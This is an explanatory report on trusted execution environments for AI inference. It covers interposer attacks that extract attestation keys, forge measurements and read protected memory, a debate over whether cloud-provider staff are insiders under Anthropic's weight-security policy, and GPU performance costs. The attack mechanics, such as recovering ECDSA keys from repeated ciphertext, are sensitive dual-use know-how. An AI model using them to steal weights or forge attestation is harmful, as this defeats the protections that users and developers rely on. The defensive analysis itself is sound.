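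Checking a server's firmware version cannot protect against a flaw that has not yet been fixed. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and AMD released the fix for the EPYC 9005 series on 26 November. Until then, even the newest firmware was vulnerable, so a server could pass the strictest version check and still be open to the attack. If a malicious provider had found the flaw earlier and kept it secret, servers would have been exposed for longer.

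AMD published its notice on Fabricked on 14 April 2026, 139 days after that fix. A hospital that raised its minimum version only when AMD announced a flaw would have accepted vulnerable servers until then. Requiring each new version soon after its release would have protected the hospital earlier, at the risk of losing service. Neither policy can undo a theft. If a host had copied a developer's weights in September 2025, it could have installed the fix on the same server in November and passed every later check.

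## What physical access adds

AMD has released new firmware in response to the software attacks on SEV-SNP, but it plans no fix for TEE.fail, an attack made public in October 2025. TEE.fail requires someone to open the server and place an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module, which the fifth premise assumes nobody does.

The premise used to look safer because the equipment needed for an attack was expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) described an attack that observed which memory addresses a protected program used, because addresses are sent to memory unencrypted. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) cites a cost of about $170,000 for such a set-up. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their own from second-hand equipment for less than $1,000, and it revealed more than the addresses.

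### Why servers have weaker memory encryption

Intel's early SGX processors, made for PCs, protected memory better than its server processors do today. According to *TEE Anchor*, they varied the encryption with every write, so an observer could not recognise a repeated value. They also guaranteed freshness, meaning that memory returned the value last written, not an older one.

A common way to provide both is to give each 64-byte block of memory a counter that increases with every write. The processor mixes the counter into the encryption and rejects a block whose counter is out of date. But an attacker could replay an old counter along with the old data, so further counters protect the first ones, forming a tree whose top stays inside the processor.

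The tree grows with the memory. If counters take eight bytes each and the processor groups them in eights, 512 MB of memory needs 8 layers and 1 TB needs 12. The lowest layer alone is an eighth the size of the memory, or 128 GB for 1 TB. A single read may require a check at every layer.

Chuang and colleagues say Intel gave up these two protections on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up 140 GB, about 260 times the earlier 512 MB. AMD's SEV-SNP also lacks both protections.

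Current servers encrypt a value P at address A with a key K, so the ciphertext is

C = E<sub>K</sub>(A, P).

The method is called deterministic encryption because it doesn't change from one write to the next. Equal values written to the same address produce the same ciphertext. Old ciphertext still decrypts correctly, so an attacker can replay it.

Suppose a program always stores the result of a patient's HIV test at the same address, in a block that contains nothing else. An observer sees one of two ciphertexts there. An observer who learns which one means "positive" can read every later patient's result without the key. Free text is harder to read this way because the cipher encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and long passages rarely repeat exactly.

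### How repeated ciphertext reveals a key

WireTap, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published in autumn 2025, used this weakness against SGX. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the attack used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the key that signs SGX attestation reports. It worked on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. TEE.fail, by largely the same team, extended the attack to DDR5, which current servers use. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected.

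Both attacks are passive, so the device only observes. TEE.fail targeted an Intel enclave that certifies the keys for all TDX and SGX reports on a machine. To sign, the enclave multiplies a known point on an elliptic curve by a secret number, k, which it uses only once. It first fills a table with multiples of the point, which anyone can calculate. It then works through k a few bits at a time, looking up the table entry for each group of bits.

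Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the enclave filled the table. When the enclave later used an entry, they recognised its ciphertext and learned the corresponding bits of k. With a 16-entry table, each lookup would reveal four bits, so 64 lookups would reveal a 256-bit number.

Anyone who knows k can calculate the private signing key from a single signature. In ECDSA, the usual signature method of this kind, a signature consists of two public numbers, r and s. If h is the hash of the message and d is the private key, then

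s = (h + rd)/k, and therefore d = (sk − h)/r,

where all arithmetic is modulo a large prime number. In a toy version with the prime 101, let h = 10, r = 3, s = 87 and k = 5. Then sk − h = 425, which leaves 21 after division by 101, and 21/3 gives the private key, 7.

The machine had the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a system with all current security updates, so a hospital that required the latest firmware would have accepted it.

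Chuang and colleagues used the same approach on AMD's Zen 5 processors to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's signing code was constant-time, as AMD recommends, but constant-time code hides only timing and memory addresses, so repeated values were still visible. AMD's option for hiding ciphertext did not help either, because it hides the ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from a device on the memory connection.

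TEE.fail also needs control of the operating system's kernel, so that the attacker can direct the chosen data to the memory module fitted with the interposer. The provider's administrators already control the host, so this requirement is little obstacle to them. The attack takes three minutes, according to an account in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

### One stolen key can vouch for any machine

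A hospital that checks an Intel attestation report follows a chain of signatures. Intel certifies a key that belongs to one processor, that key certifies an attestation key, and the attestation key signs the report. Chuang and colleagues extracted one such processor key, which let them certify their own attestation keys and sign reports with any measurement, on any computer.

An attacker therefore doesn't have to open any server in the cloud company's data centre. Someone could buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and give the key to a dishonest administrator at the company. The administrator could start an ordinary virtual machine, attach a forged report that describes the developer's approved program, and read whatever the hospital sent. If the hospital accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, a key stolen from any one of them can defeat its check. Intel can revoke a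 stolen key's certificate, but only after it learns of the theft.

The forged reports undermined NVIDIA's attestation too. Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX virtual machines, and found that they could present an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They then ran two programs without TEE protection, a tool for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. They did not have to break the GPU, because its report shows only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere. The customer relies on software in the processor's TEE to confirm that this GPU is doing the work, and if the TEE is fake, its software can present a report from any genuine GPU.

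Sharing a key among many machines creates a similar risk. Secret, a blockchain network that runs private programs in SGX, gives every participating machine the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted the private key of one machine's enclave from memory traffic and used it to obtain the network's master key. A developer that releases the same key for its weights to thousands of servers faces much the same risk.

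### How old ciphertext misleads the processor

Active interposers can exploit the lack of freshness because they change the memory traffic. Battering RAM, also from autumn 2025, used a $50 device on DDR4 servers. The device behaved normally at first, then redirected protected addresses to locations the attacker controlled. According to The Hacker News (2025), this let the attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory under both SGX and SEV-SNP. The attack does not work on DDR5, which sends commands to memory in a different format.

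DDRop, which became public in September 2026, works on DDR5 by making the memory module discard a new value and keep the old one, without the processor detecting it. In the earlier example of the corrected dose, the model would again read 50 mg. AMD's record of page ownership blocks forbidden writes by the hypervisor, but it would not detect this attack, because the hypervisor writes nothing.

De Meulemeester and colleagues put the cost of parts for each interposer at $159, not counting labour or research. An attacker can install it in minutes during a single visit, and afterwards needs only control of the host's software. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed.

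On Intel TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to take over a translation table, which maps a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. Before a new table is used, the TDX module clears it by writing empty entries. The interposer dropped those writes, so the attacker's prepared entries stayed in place. The takeover worked every time and let the attacker's own virtual machine reach any physical address in the server's memory.

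The attacker's next options depend on which integrity mode TDX uses. By default, TDX uses logical integrity, which relies on the ownership bit alone. The optional cryptographic integrity mode adds the 28-bit check value.

| Result on Intel TDX | Default mode (logical integrity) | Optional mode (cryptographic integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| Read another virtual machine's private memory | Yes | Not shown |
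| Put another virtual machine into debug mode | Yes | Not shown |
| Forge the launch measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine | Yes | Yes |

To turn on debugging, the attacker overwrites the victim's settings with data encrypted under the wrong key. The processor decrypts this into random-looking bits, so each attempt has a 50% chance of setting the debug bit, and five attempts have a 97% chance. The host can then copy the victim's memory in readable form and restore the original settings. The victim's attestation looks the same afterwards.

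The optional mode stops this because the check value does not match data written under another virtual machine's key. But the attacker's own virtual machine writes under its own key, so its check values are correct. The attacker can replace that machine's measurement with the measurement of the developer's approved program, and the TDX module will put the false measurement in a valid report. Cryptographic integrity therefore protects a hospital already connected to a genuine TEE from the debug attack, but a hospital opening a new connection could still send its records to the attacker's virtual machine.

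The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read data from it. The researchers could also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP, but they describe forged attestation only for Intel.

| Attack | Cost of the device | Memory | What the device does | Main result |
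|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (autumn 2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Observes | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (autumn 2025) | $50 | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Corrupted or replayed memory under SGX and SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Observes | Extracted keys that can sign any SGX or TDX report; also took signing keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine |
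| DDRop (September 2026) | Under $200 | DDR5 | Drops writes | Broke TDX's integrity and forged measurements; also affects SEV-SNP |

All four attacks target the main processor's memory, and none reads a GPU's own memory. But prompts and weights normally pass through the processor's TEE on their way to the GPU.

### Outside the vendors' promises

Intel and AMD say they never promised to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel says TEE.fail does not change its earlier statement that physical attacks are out of scope.

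The reply is accurate, since both companies' documents had already excluded such attacks, but it is of little use to a customer who bought a TEE to avoid trusting the machine's operator. Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use server TEEs for this purpose, even though the TEEs rely on the operator for physical security. They advise that users "must ensure they trust their cloud".

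De Meulemeester and colleagues make a similar objection. Vendors sell confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider, which has the easiest access to the hardware. A vendor may reasonably decline to defend against physical attacks by strangers, but excluding physical attacks altogether also excludes those by the provider.

### Guards who work for the provider

Operators reply that their servers are in guarded data centres. Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, a system for assembling blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TDX, and showed that a malicious operator could extract secret settings and profit by trading ahead of users without detection. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet and other software for the Ethereum blockchain, made the operators' argument in response. It said the researchers had attacked a test installation in a laboratory. In the real system,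 operators may use only approved clouds, and Flashbots checks their internet addresses as well as their attestation.

This works well against a BuilderNet operator who rents a machine and cannot enter the building. It would also help protect the hospital from the developer, who rents machines from the cloud company. It does nothing against the cloud company itself, which employs the guards and decides whom they let in.

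A single dishonest employee of the cloud company is an intermediate case. The attacks require both physical access and control of the host, which a company can give to different people. Suppose 500 technicians can open the servers, 50 administrators control the hosts, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of accepting a bribe. The chance that at least one person accepts is about 4.9% among the technicians and 0.5% among the administrators. If these are independent, the chance that both groups include someone who accepts is about 0.02%. However, a determined briber would approach both groups, and the accomplices need not act at the same time, because DDRop's device can stay in the server after the technician leaves.

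Someone can also install the device while the server is being delivered. De Meulemeester and colleagues list this as a possible route, along with contractors who have access to the racks and physical access compelled by law enforcement, and guards at the entrance would not stop any of these.

If the company as a whole is the adversary, the customer's remaining protection is the company's concern for its reputation. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, argue that a provider that physically attacked its own servers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. This argument is somewhat stronger for a trusted execution environment than for an ordinary cloud machine, where one administrator can copy memory with a command, because a physical attack needs more people and leaves a device that somebody might find. But the customer cannot inspect the server,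 and the debug attack leaves the attestation unchanged, so the customer would probably learn of the attack only if an employee disclosed it.

### Proving where a machine stands

Attestation shows what software is running, but not where. A developer could tell the hospital that its model runs in Google's cloud but keep the server in a rented garage, and an ordinary TDX report would look just as valid. Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a second piece of evidence, a "Proof of Cloud", to address this.

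It comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records what software a machine has started and signs the record. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its own data centres. A dishonest operator might try to run the workload in the garage and forward all the TPM's questions to an honest machine in the cloud. The design counters this in several steps:

1. The confidential virtual machine includes a hash of its TPM's public key in its attestation report, which ties the two pieces of evidence together.
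2. The TPM's key works only while the host runs the approved software.
3. The hospital sends a fresh random number, which both pieces of evidence must contain.
4. The hospital checks that the cloud company certified the TPM, and that the TPM and the processor recorded the same software in the virtual machine.

The cloud company's certificate identifies the particular machine. The match in step 4 does not, because two servers with the same software produce the same records.

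Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype with Intel TDX on Google Cloud's bare-metal servers, each of which one customer rents whole. On these servers, the evidence starts from a physical TPM and also covers the hypervisor. An operator who modified the hypervisor to spy on the workload could no longer use the TPM's key. On ordinary confidential virtual machines, the provider runs the TPM as software, so the evidence depends on the provider running it honestly. The design does not work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which does not yet record enough about software loaded after launch.

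The paper proves that an operator with full control of the host's software cannot fake the location, assuming that the provider does not tamper with its hardware. It describes the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". The hospital can therefore use the method to check a developer's claim about where its model runs, but not to protect itself from the cloud company. The method assumes that the fifth premise holds for the cloud company's physical conduct.

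The proof also assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature, but TEE.fail made such forgery possible. An attacker with a stolen key might rent an honest cloud server, take its TPM's evidence and forge a matching processor report. One defence is to check the processor's identity number, which a thief cannot change without invalidating Intel's certificate. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the provider signs statements identifying the processors it owns, so a customer could reject a report from any other processor. Rezabek and colleagues recommend combining the endorsement with their own method, because ownership alone does not show that the hypervisor is unmodified.

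Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which users accept only specific processors they know are in secure places. They say several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or such lists. If the hospital used a list, a key from a server in someone's garage would be useless. The list would not help if somebody extracted the key of a listed server inside the data centre.

Location evidence can also reveal more than a customer wants. For example, a TPM's certificate may include the server's region and zone. To limit what is disclosed, the virtual machine can check the evidence itself and release only a yes or no, or it can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the underlying details.

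### Stronger memory and its price

The lasting remedy is to restore two protections that servers no longer have, encryption that changes with every write and a check on freshness. This takes new processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in its current ones. The researchers expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future, and say that strong protection for a terabyte of memory needs more research. Until that research succeeds, restoring these protections will require extra memory for counters and extra reads to check them, which slow machines that companies buy largely for their speed.

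Giving the strongest protection only to the small enclaves that sign attestation reports would be a compromise, but it would leave applications exposed. The signing enclaves would fit easily in 512 MB, and thieves could no longer extract the key used to vouch for every other machine. Applications, however, would remain in memory with the weaker encryption. In the attack on Secret, Chuang and colleagues took the network's master key by reading an application's own key from memory, without touching the signing enclaves. The hospital's records and the developer's weights would be just as exposed.

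Other projects try to protect the hardware from attackers. Flashbots has started an initiative to build TEEs that withstand physical and supply-chain attacks, and it cites FlexHEG, a project on physically secure hardware for AI in the cloud. Another project, spaceTEE, puts the computer in a satellite and verifies that it is there. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an independent authority could certify servers outside the large clouds, using tamper-evident enclosures and records of attempted break-ins. This could also help a hospital that distrusts its cloud company, if the authority, rather than the company, controlled the enclosure.

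## Are a cloud provider's staff insiders? The dispute over Anthropic's model weights

A developer that runs its model on another company's servers has to decide whether to treat that company's staff as outsiders to defend against or as trusted insiders. In November 2025, this question led to a public argument about Anthropic's security policy. Oliver Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from thieves at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run its models, and was probably failing to do so. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, replied.

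### What the policy promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, took effect on 14 May 2025. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had not established that the model needed these protections, but could not rule it out. One worry was that people with basic scientific training might use such a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

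Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the security standard in full. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including attempts by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

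A footnote to "internal employees" divides insiders into two groups. Basic insiders have no access to the systems that process the weights, and Anthropic promised robust controls against them. A sophisticated insider is someone with standing access to "systems that process model weights", or someone who can ask for temporary access to them. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard. Before version 2.2, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the change as a minor revision.

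### Habryka's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams, including those at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. The weights run in those companies' ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give such a team physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could copy the weights from a running server.

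If all four are true, Anthropic was not meeting its own standard.

On the first premise, Habryka thought that neither of two possible exemptions applied. The first was for "insiders", which he and everyone he had asked took to mean people who work at Anthropic. The second was for about ten highly capable groups, and he thought it did not apply because this theft would need neither state backing nor unknown software flaws. He argued that if Amazon and Google counted as such groups, far more than ten organisations would qualify.

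He inferred the second premise from the many cloud regions where customers could use Claude. Anthropic's documents now largely support it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's AI services among the places where the company offered Claude Opus 4.6, which required ASL-3 protection. The report separately lists AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds for a government version of Claude, which suggests that the commercial models run in ordinary facilities.

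The third premise is a judgement about how the cloud companies work. Habryka suggested that an executive could have access logs altered, or have a new copy of the model sent to a machine the team controlled. He doubted that Anthropic had cameras in these data centres or tamper-proof records of who entered them. Even if it did, he said, it could hardly confirm that the records covered the right machines.

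Habryka cited the confidential inference paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic for the fourth premise. Most of the paper's recommendations were not standard practice in data centres. The interposer attacks on TEEs support him, but none read a GPU's memory, so they do not show that the theft would be as easy as he supposed.

One participant in the discussion objected that AWS's Nitro System gives its operators no way to reach customer data, and that being near a server does not give someone access to its data. Habryka replied that data-centre hardware could not yet withstand someone free to tamper with it. Nitro's restrictions protect less well against a team that can open the server with the company's consent than against an administrator at a keyboard.

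Habryka complained that Anthropic's actions did not match its policy. He did not call the company's choice reckless, and he was unsure whether strong security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

### The replies from Clinton and Karnofsky

Clinton wrote that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, with no exceptions for clouds, but he would not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the three companies could extract the weights even if a senior executive approved. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

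The two answers are compatible but offer different assurances. Anthropic might hold cloud companies to the same standard as itself, but that standard might not cover a theft led by a cloud company's executives.

Karnofsky also said that this kind of theft was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. He added that the theft would matter little for the risks the policy was meant to reduce. At this level of capability, he worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups, and he thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat.

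This is a reasonable account of what a policy on catastrophic risk should prioritise. If Google stole Claude to improve its own models, terrorists would gain little directly. However, the policy named corporate espionage teams among the attackers Anthropic would resist, and did not limit these to attackers likely to cause a catastrophe. A company that builds competing models has more use for Claude's weights than most other companies.

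### Access to the machines or to the weights

When Habryka quoted the footnote's definition, Karnofsky said he had associated sophisticated insiders with people who had authorised access to the weights. He did not know why the policy referred to the systems instead. He later added that he thought the standard did cover attacks by cloud employees who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he was not responsible for that assessment.

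The table shows how the promise changes with the meaning of "sophisticated insider".

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Cloud technician who can open the servers | Cloud executive authorised to access the weights | What the promise requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can reach machines that process the weights | Excluded | Excluded | No protection against either |
| Anyone, at any company, with authorised access to the weights | Covered | Excluded | The technician must be unable to steal the weights |
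| Only people at Anthropic | Covered | Covered | Neither must be able to steal the weights |

The phrase "systems that process model weights" fits the first row best. A technician who maintains a server has access to the system, with or without authorisation to see the weights. But this matters only if the technician is an insider, and most of the textual evidence suggests that they are not. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees". The policy's changelog justifies the exclusion by citing the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft. The ASL-3 report also lists attacks on cloud providers as supply chain attacks, separately from coercion of Anthropic's employees.

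Karnofsky found some support for a broader meaning of "insider" in guidance on insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. People who work for a supplier can pose many of the same problems as employees, because both have legitimate access that a security team cannot simply remove. He also argued that a company has its own reasons to keep the group of insiders small and well vetted. That is true of a company's own staff, but Anthropic does not hire or supervise Amazon's technicians.

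Habryka has the better reading of the document, but that settles only whether Anthropic promised protection, not whether it provided it. Karnofsky's later reading also required Anthropic to be protected against cloud staff without authorised access, and neither side published evidence that could show whether it was.

The two men also disagreed about how many people the broad definition covered. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and thought that people at Anthropic would outnumber the outsiders who met the definition. Their claims do not directly conflict, since Habryka was counting people who could reach the machines and Karnofsky those with permission to access the weights.

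Excluding a large group of insiders would also weaken the promised protection against other attackers. Another critic in the discussion pointed out that criminal hackers commonly break in by taking over an insider's account. If the standard does not require protection against what that account can do, it is harder to see how it protects against a criminal who has hijacked it.

### How likely was such a theft?

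Habryka offered three estimates, all of them personal guesses:

- a 50% chance that at least one of the three cloud companies had a team capable of the theft;
- about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year;
- a 75% chance that a neutral third party would accept his reading of the policy.

The year ended in November 2026, but the 6% figure is hard to check because a successful theft might never become public.

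In a related exchange, Habryka imagined that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and that stealing Claude would make Microsoft 10% more likely to have it. If that means ten percentage points, the theft would be worth 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of being caught, it would pay unless discovery cost Microsoft more than 30% of its value. His opponent replied that executives would not treat the theft as a business calculation, because it would be a serious crime and they could go to prison. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests despite the legal danger.

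### RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level describes the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their ordinary operations |
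| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

RAND's report does not settle who counts as an insider. A participant in the Habryka discussion searched it and found that SL3 aims to reduce "insider threats (e.g., company employees)". The "e.g." allows for other insiders, but nearly every passage on the subject mentioned only employees.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic read SL4 and SL5 as the levels that keep the key for the weights inside a TEE. The executive in Habryka's argument would still have a route to the weights through physical attacks, which the makers of current TEEs do not promise to stop. A developer aiming for these levels therefore needs both a TEE and control over the building and the hardware.

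### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, with Karnofsky leading the work. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain that the new version keeps the commitment to ASL-3 protections but turns SL4 from a future commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry. They also report that Karnofsky thinks SL5 is not currently possible.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has no rule about cloud providers' staff. For the most capable models, it recommends protection from malicious insiders with the highest levels of access. The controls it suggests apply to "employees and contractors", including the developer's chief executive. A cloud company might count as a contractor, but the policy does not say so.

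Another passage could exempt the cloud companies. It recommends that security at this level be strong enough to stop the most capable attackers who are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. No such regime exists yet, but if Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all joined one, Anthropic could meet the recommendation without defending its weights against the executive in Habryka's argument.

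During the dispute, Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the wording. But an appendix to the February 2026 risk report still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". In the same appendix, Anthropic says it designed its security program to protect ASL-3 weights from corporate espionage. It is still unclear whether this includes espionage by the companies that host the weights.

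ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the next report, says that sophisticated insiders remain out of scope. By this account, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop them or the most capable state attackers. It also expects weight theft to become harder to prevent as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in quality.

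Anthropic relies on requirements and audits for the cloud companies themselves. The ASL-3 report says partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, as well as audit logs and approval for access to deployed models. In July 2026 Anthropic said vendors hosting its data or infrastructure must also accept contractual security terms, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. These measures make it harder for a single technician to steal the weights, but the people who run them report to the executives who might order a theft.

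### Whether TEEs protect the weights

The February risk report lists ten notable controls for protecting weights, and none is a TEE. Most restrict Anthropic's own staff, devices and accounts. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to the systems that hold them.

Limits on outgoing network traffic could also slow a thief inside a data centre. At 10 megabytes per second, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 56 hours, leaving time for monitoring software to detect the transfer. But the cloud company controls the physical network, and a team with access to the server could copy the weights to its own equipment.

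Anthropic may still use TEEs, since the list covers only notable controls and the company withholds some security details. A participant in an earlier discussion believed that the weights already ran in locked-down TEEs that received keys only when needed, but gave no source. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under "extreme security practices", but a prototype is not evidence of how the models that customers use today are protected.

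Other developers run models in TEEs on machines they do not own. Apple does so on Google's servers, and Cohere sells confidential inference on other companies' clouds. However, they mainly promise to keep users' data private, and a cloud company that cannot read prompts may still be able to copy the weights.

The wording of Anthropic's policy also matters to other companies. Williams and Freund count 11 that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Any of them that rents servers from a cloud provider will have to decide whether the provider's staff are insiders.

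## The costs in speed, hardware and operation

Using a TEE to protect a developer's model weights or a hospital's records slows the workload and requires more engineering. The slowdown varies widely because it depends more on how often data and commands enter or leave the GPU than on how much the GPU calculates.

Confidential mode barely slows work inside the GPU. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) timed large matrix multiplications on NVIDIA's B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. But the same GPU received data from the main processor at only 11 gigabytes per second, compared with 55 normally, because the data had to go through encryption and a shared buffer. The slower transfer matters most while the model's weights are loading. After that, prompts and replies are small, and most of the delay is a fixed amount added to each transfer, whatever its size.

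### The Blackwell measurements

Asad and Grunseid, whose company sells confidential AI, measured how protection affects performance on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with and without protection, using the same GPUs, disks and model files. They restarted the machine between runs because earlier programs had once left a GPU in a bad state, which made a 2% loss look like 16%.

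With well-chosen settings, inference produced about 1% to 3% fewer tokens per second. Unsuitable settings cut that rate by 30% to 40%. Training on eight GPUs took 10% to 13% longer.

Much of the time goes to submitting work to the GPU, as a synthetic test shows. A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs, which the main processor normally submits one at a time. Each submission took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Asad and Grunseid then imitated one step of text generation, in which a model produces the next token for each of eight requests. The step needed 181 submissions.

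| How the processor submits the step | Without protection | With protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate submissions | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds | 2.41 times |
| One recorded unit | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds | 1.04 times |

At 12 microseconds each, 181 submissions add about 2.2 milliseconds, or about 60% of the 3.7 milliseconds by which the step grew. Each would have to add about 20 microseconds to account for the whole increase. That is possible, since Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a minimum and measured about 31 in a virtual machine with all eight GPUs. Recording the step and submitting it as one unit, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, removed nearly all the delay.

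Real serving software usually records a step in pieces. Asad and Grunseid found that vLLM, a widely used serving program, still made about 185 submissions per step. Protection cut vLLM's throughput by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, when it handled eight requests at a time. Larger batches reduce the loss because more requests share the same fixed delay.

Yin and Wang instead attribute vLLM's losses to small copies between the processor and the GPU. In their tests, these copies became 44 times slower, and 1,138 of them accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. The two studies used different GPUs and software versions, so both explanations may be right. In either case, the remedy is to make fewer transfers between the processor and the GPU.

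Some software settings increase the delay from these crossings. Serving programs often copy finished tokens back to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next step, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. With the standard version of SGLang, another serving program, a model with 8 billion weights lost 34% to 39% of its throughput on one B200. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker and tested a model with 72 billion weights. The median loss across ten combinations of prompt and reply length was 1.2%, and the worst was 6.5%. Standard serving software did not yet include this change.

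When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the results they exchange. Encryption reduced the speed of these exchanges by 10% to 18%, and small messages took about four times as long. The exchanges are heaviest while the GPUs process the prompt, so short replies lose the most speed. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for a reply of 256 tokens and 1.1% for one of 2,048. In repeated runs, the loss for the longer reply was closer to 3%. Using four GPUs reduced that loss to 1.5% and kept 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

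Training involves such exchanges at every step. A 41-billion-weight model took 15.8 seconds per step with protection and 13.95 without, a difference of 13%. With a more compact 8-bit number format, the difference rose to 24%, a result that the headline range of 10% to 13% leaves out.

### Why other studies report different losses

NVIDIA claims "nearly identical throughput" for Blackwell in confidential mode. Tinfoil (2026), another company that sells confidential AI, notes that NVIDIA's technical brief does not include the measurements behind this claim. Published tests show a much wider range of results.

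| Study | GPU | Loss of inference throughput | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | About 1–3% | Patched software and mostly long replies |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% | Shrinks with larger batches and longer prompts |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 13–27% | Standard settings, mostly single runs |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% | Two models at a fixed rate of requests |
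| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | 35–63% | Prompts and replies of 128 tokens; shrinks with larger batches |

Software explains part of the spread. In one test, Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss by turning off overlapped copying, which normally saved about 3 milliseconds per step but added about 4 in confidential mode. Commercial interest does not explain the spread, because Yin and Wang's company also sells confidential AI.

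Faster GPUs can also increase the percentage of throughput lost to protection. Suppose protection adds 2 milliseconds to every step. Throughput falls by 17% if a step takes 10 milliseconds without protection, and by 33% if a faster GPU cuts that time to 4 milliseconds.

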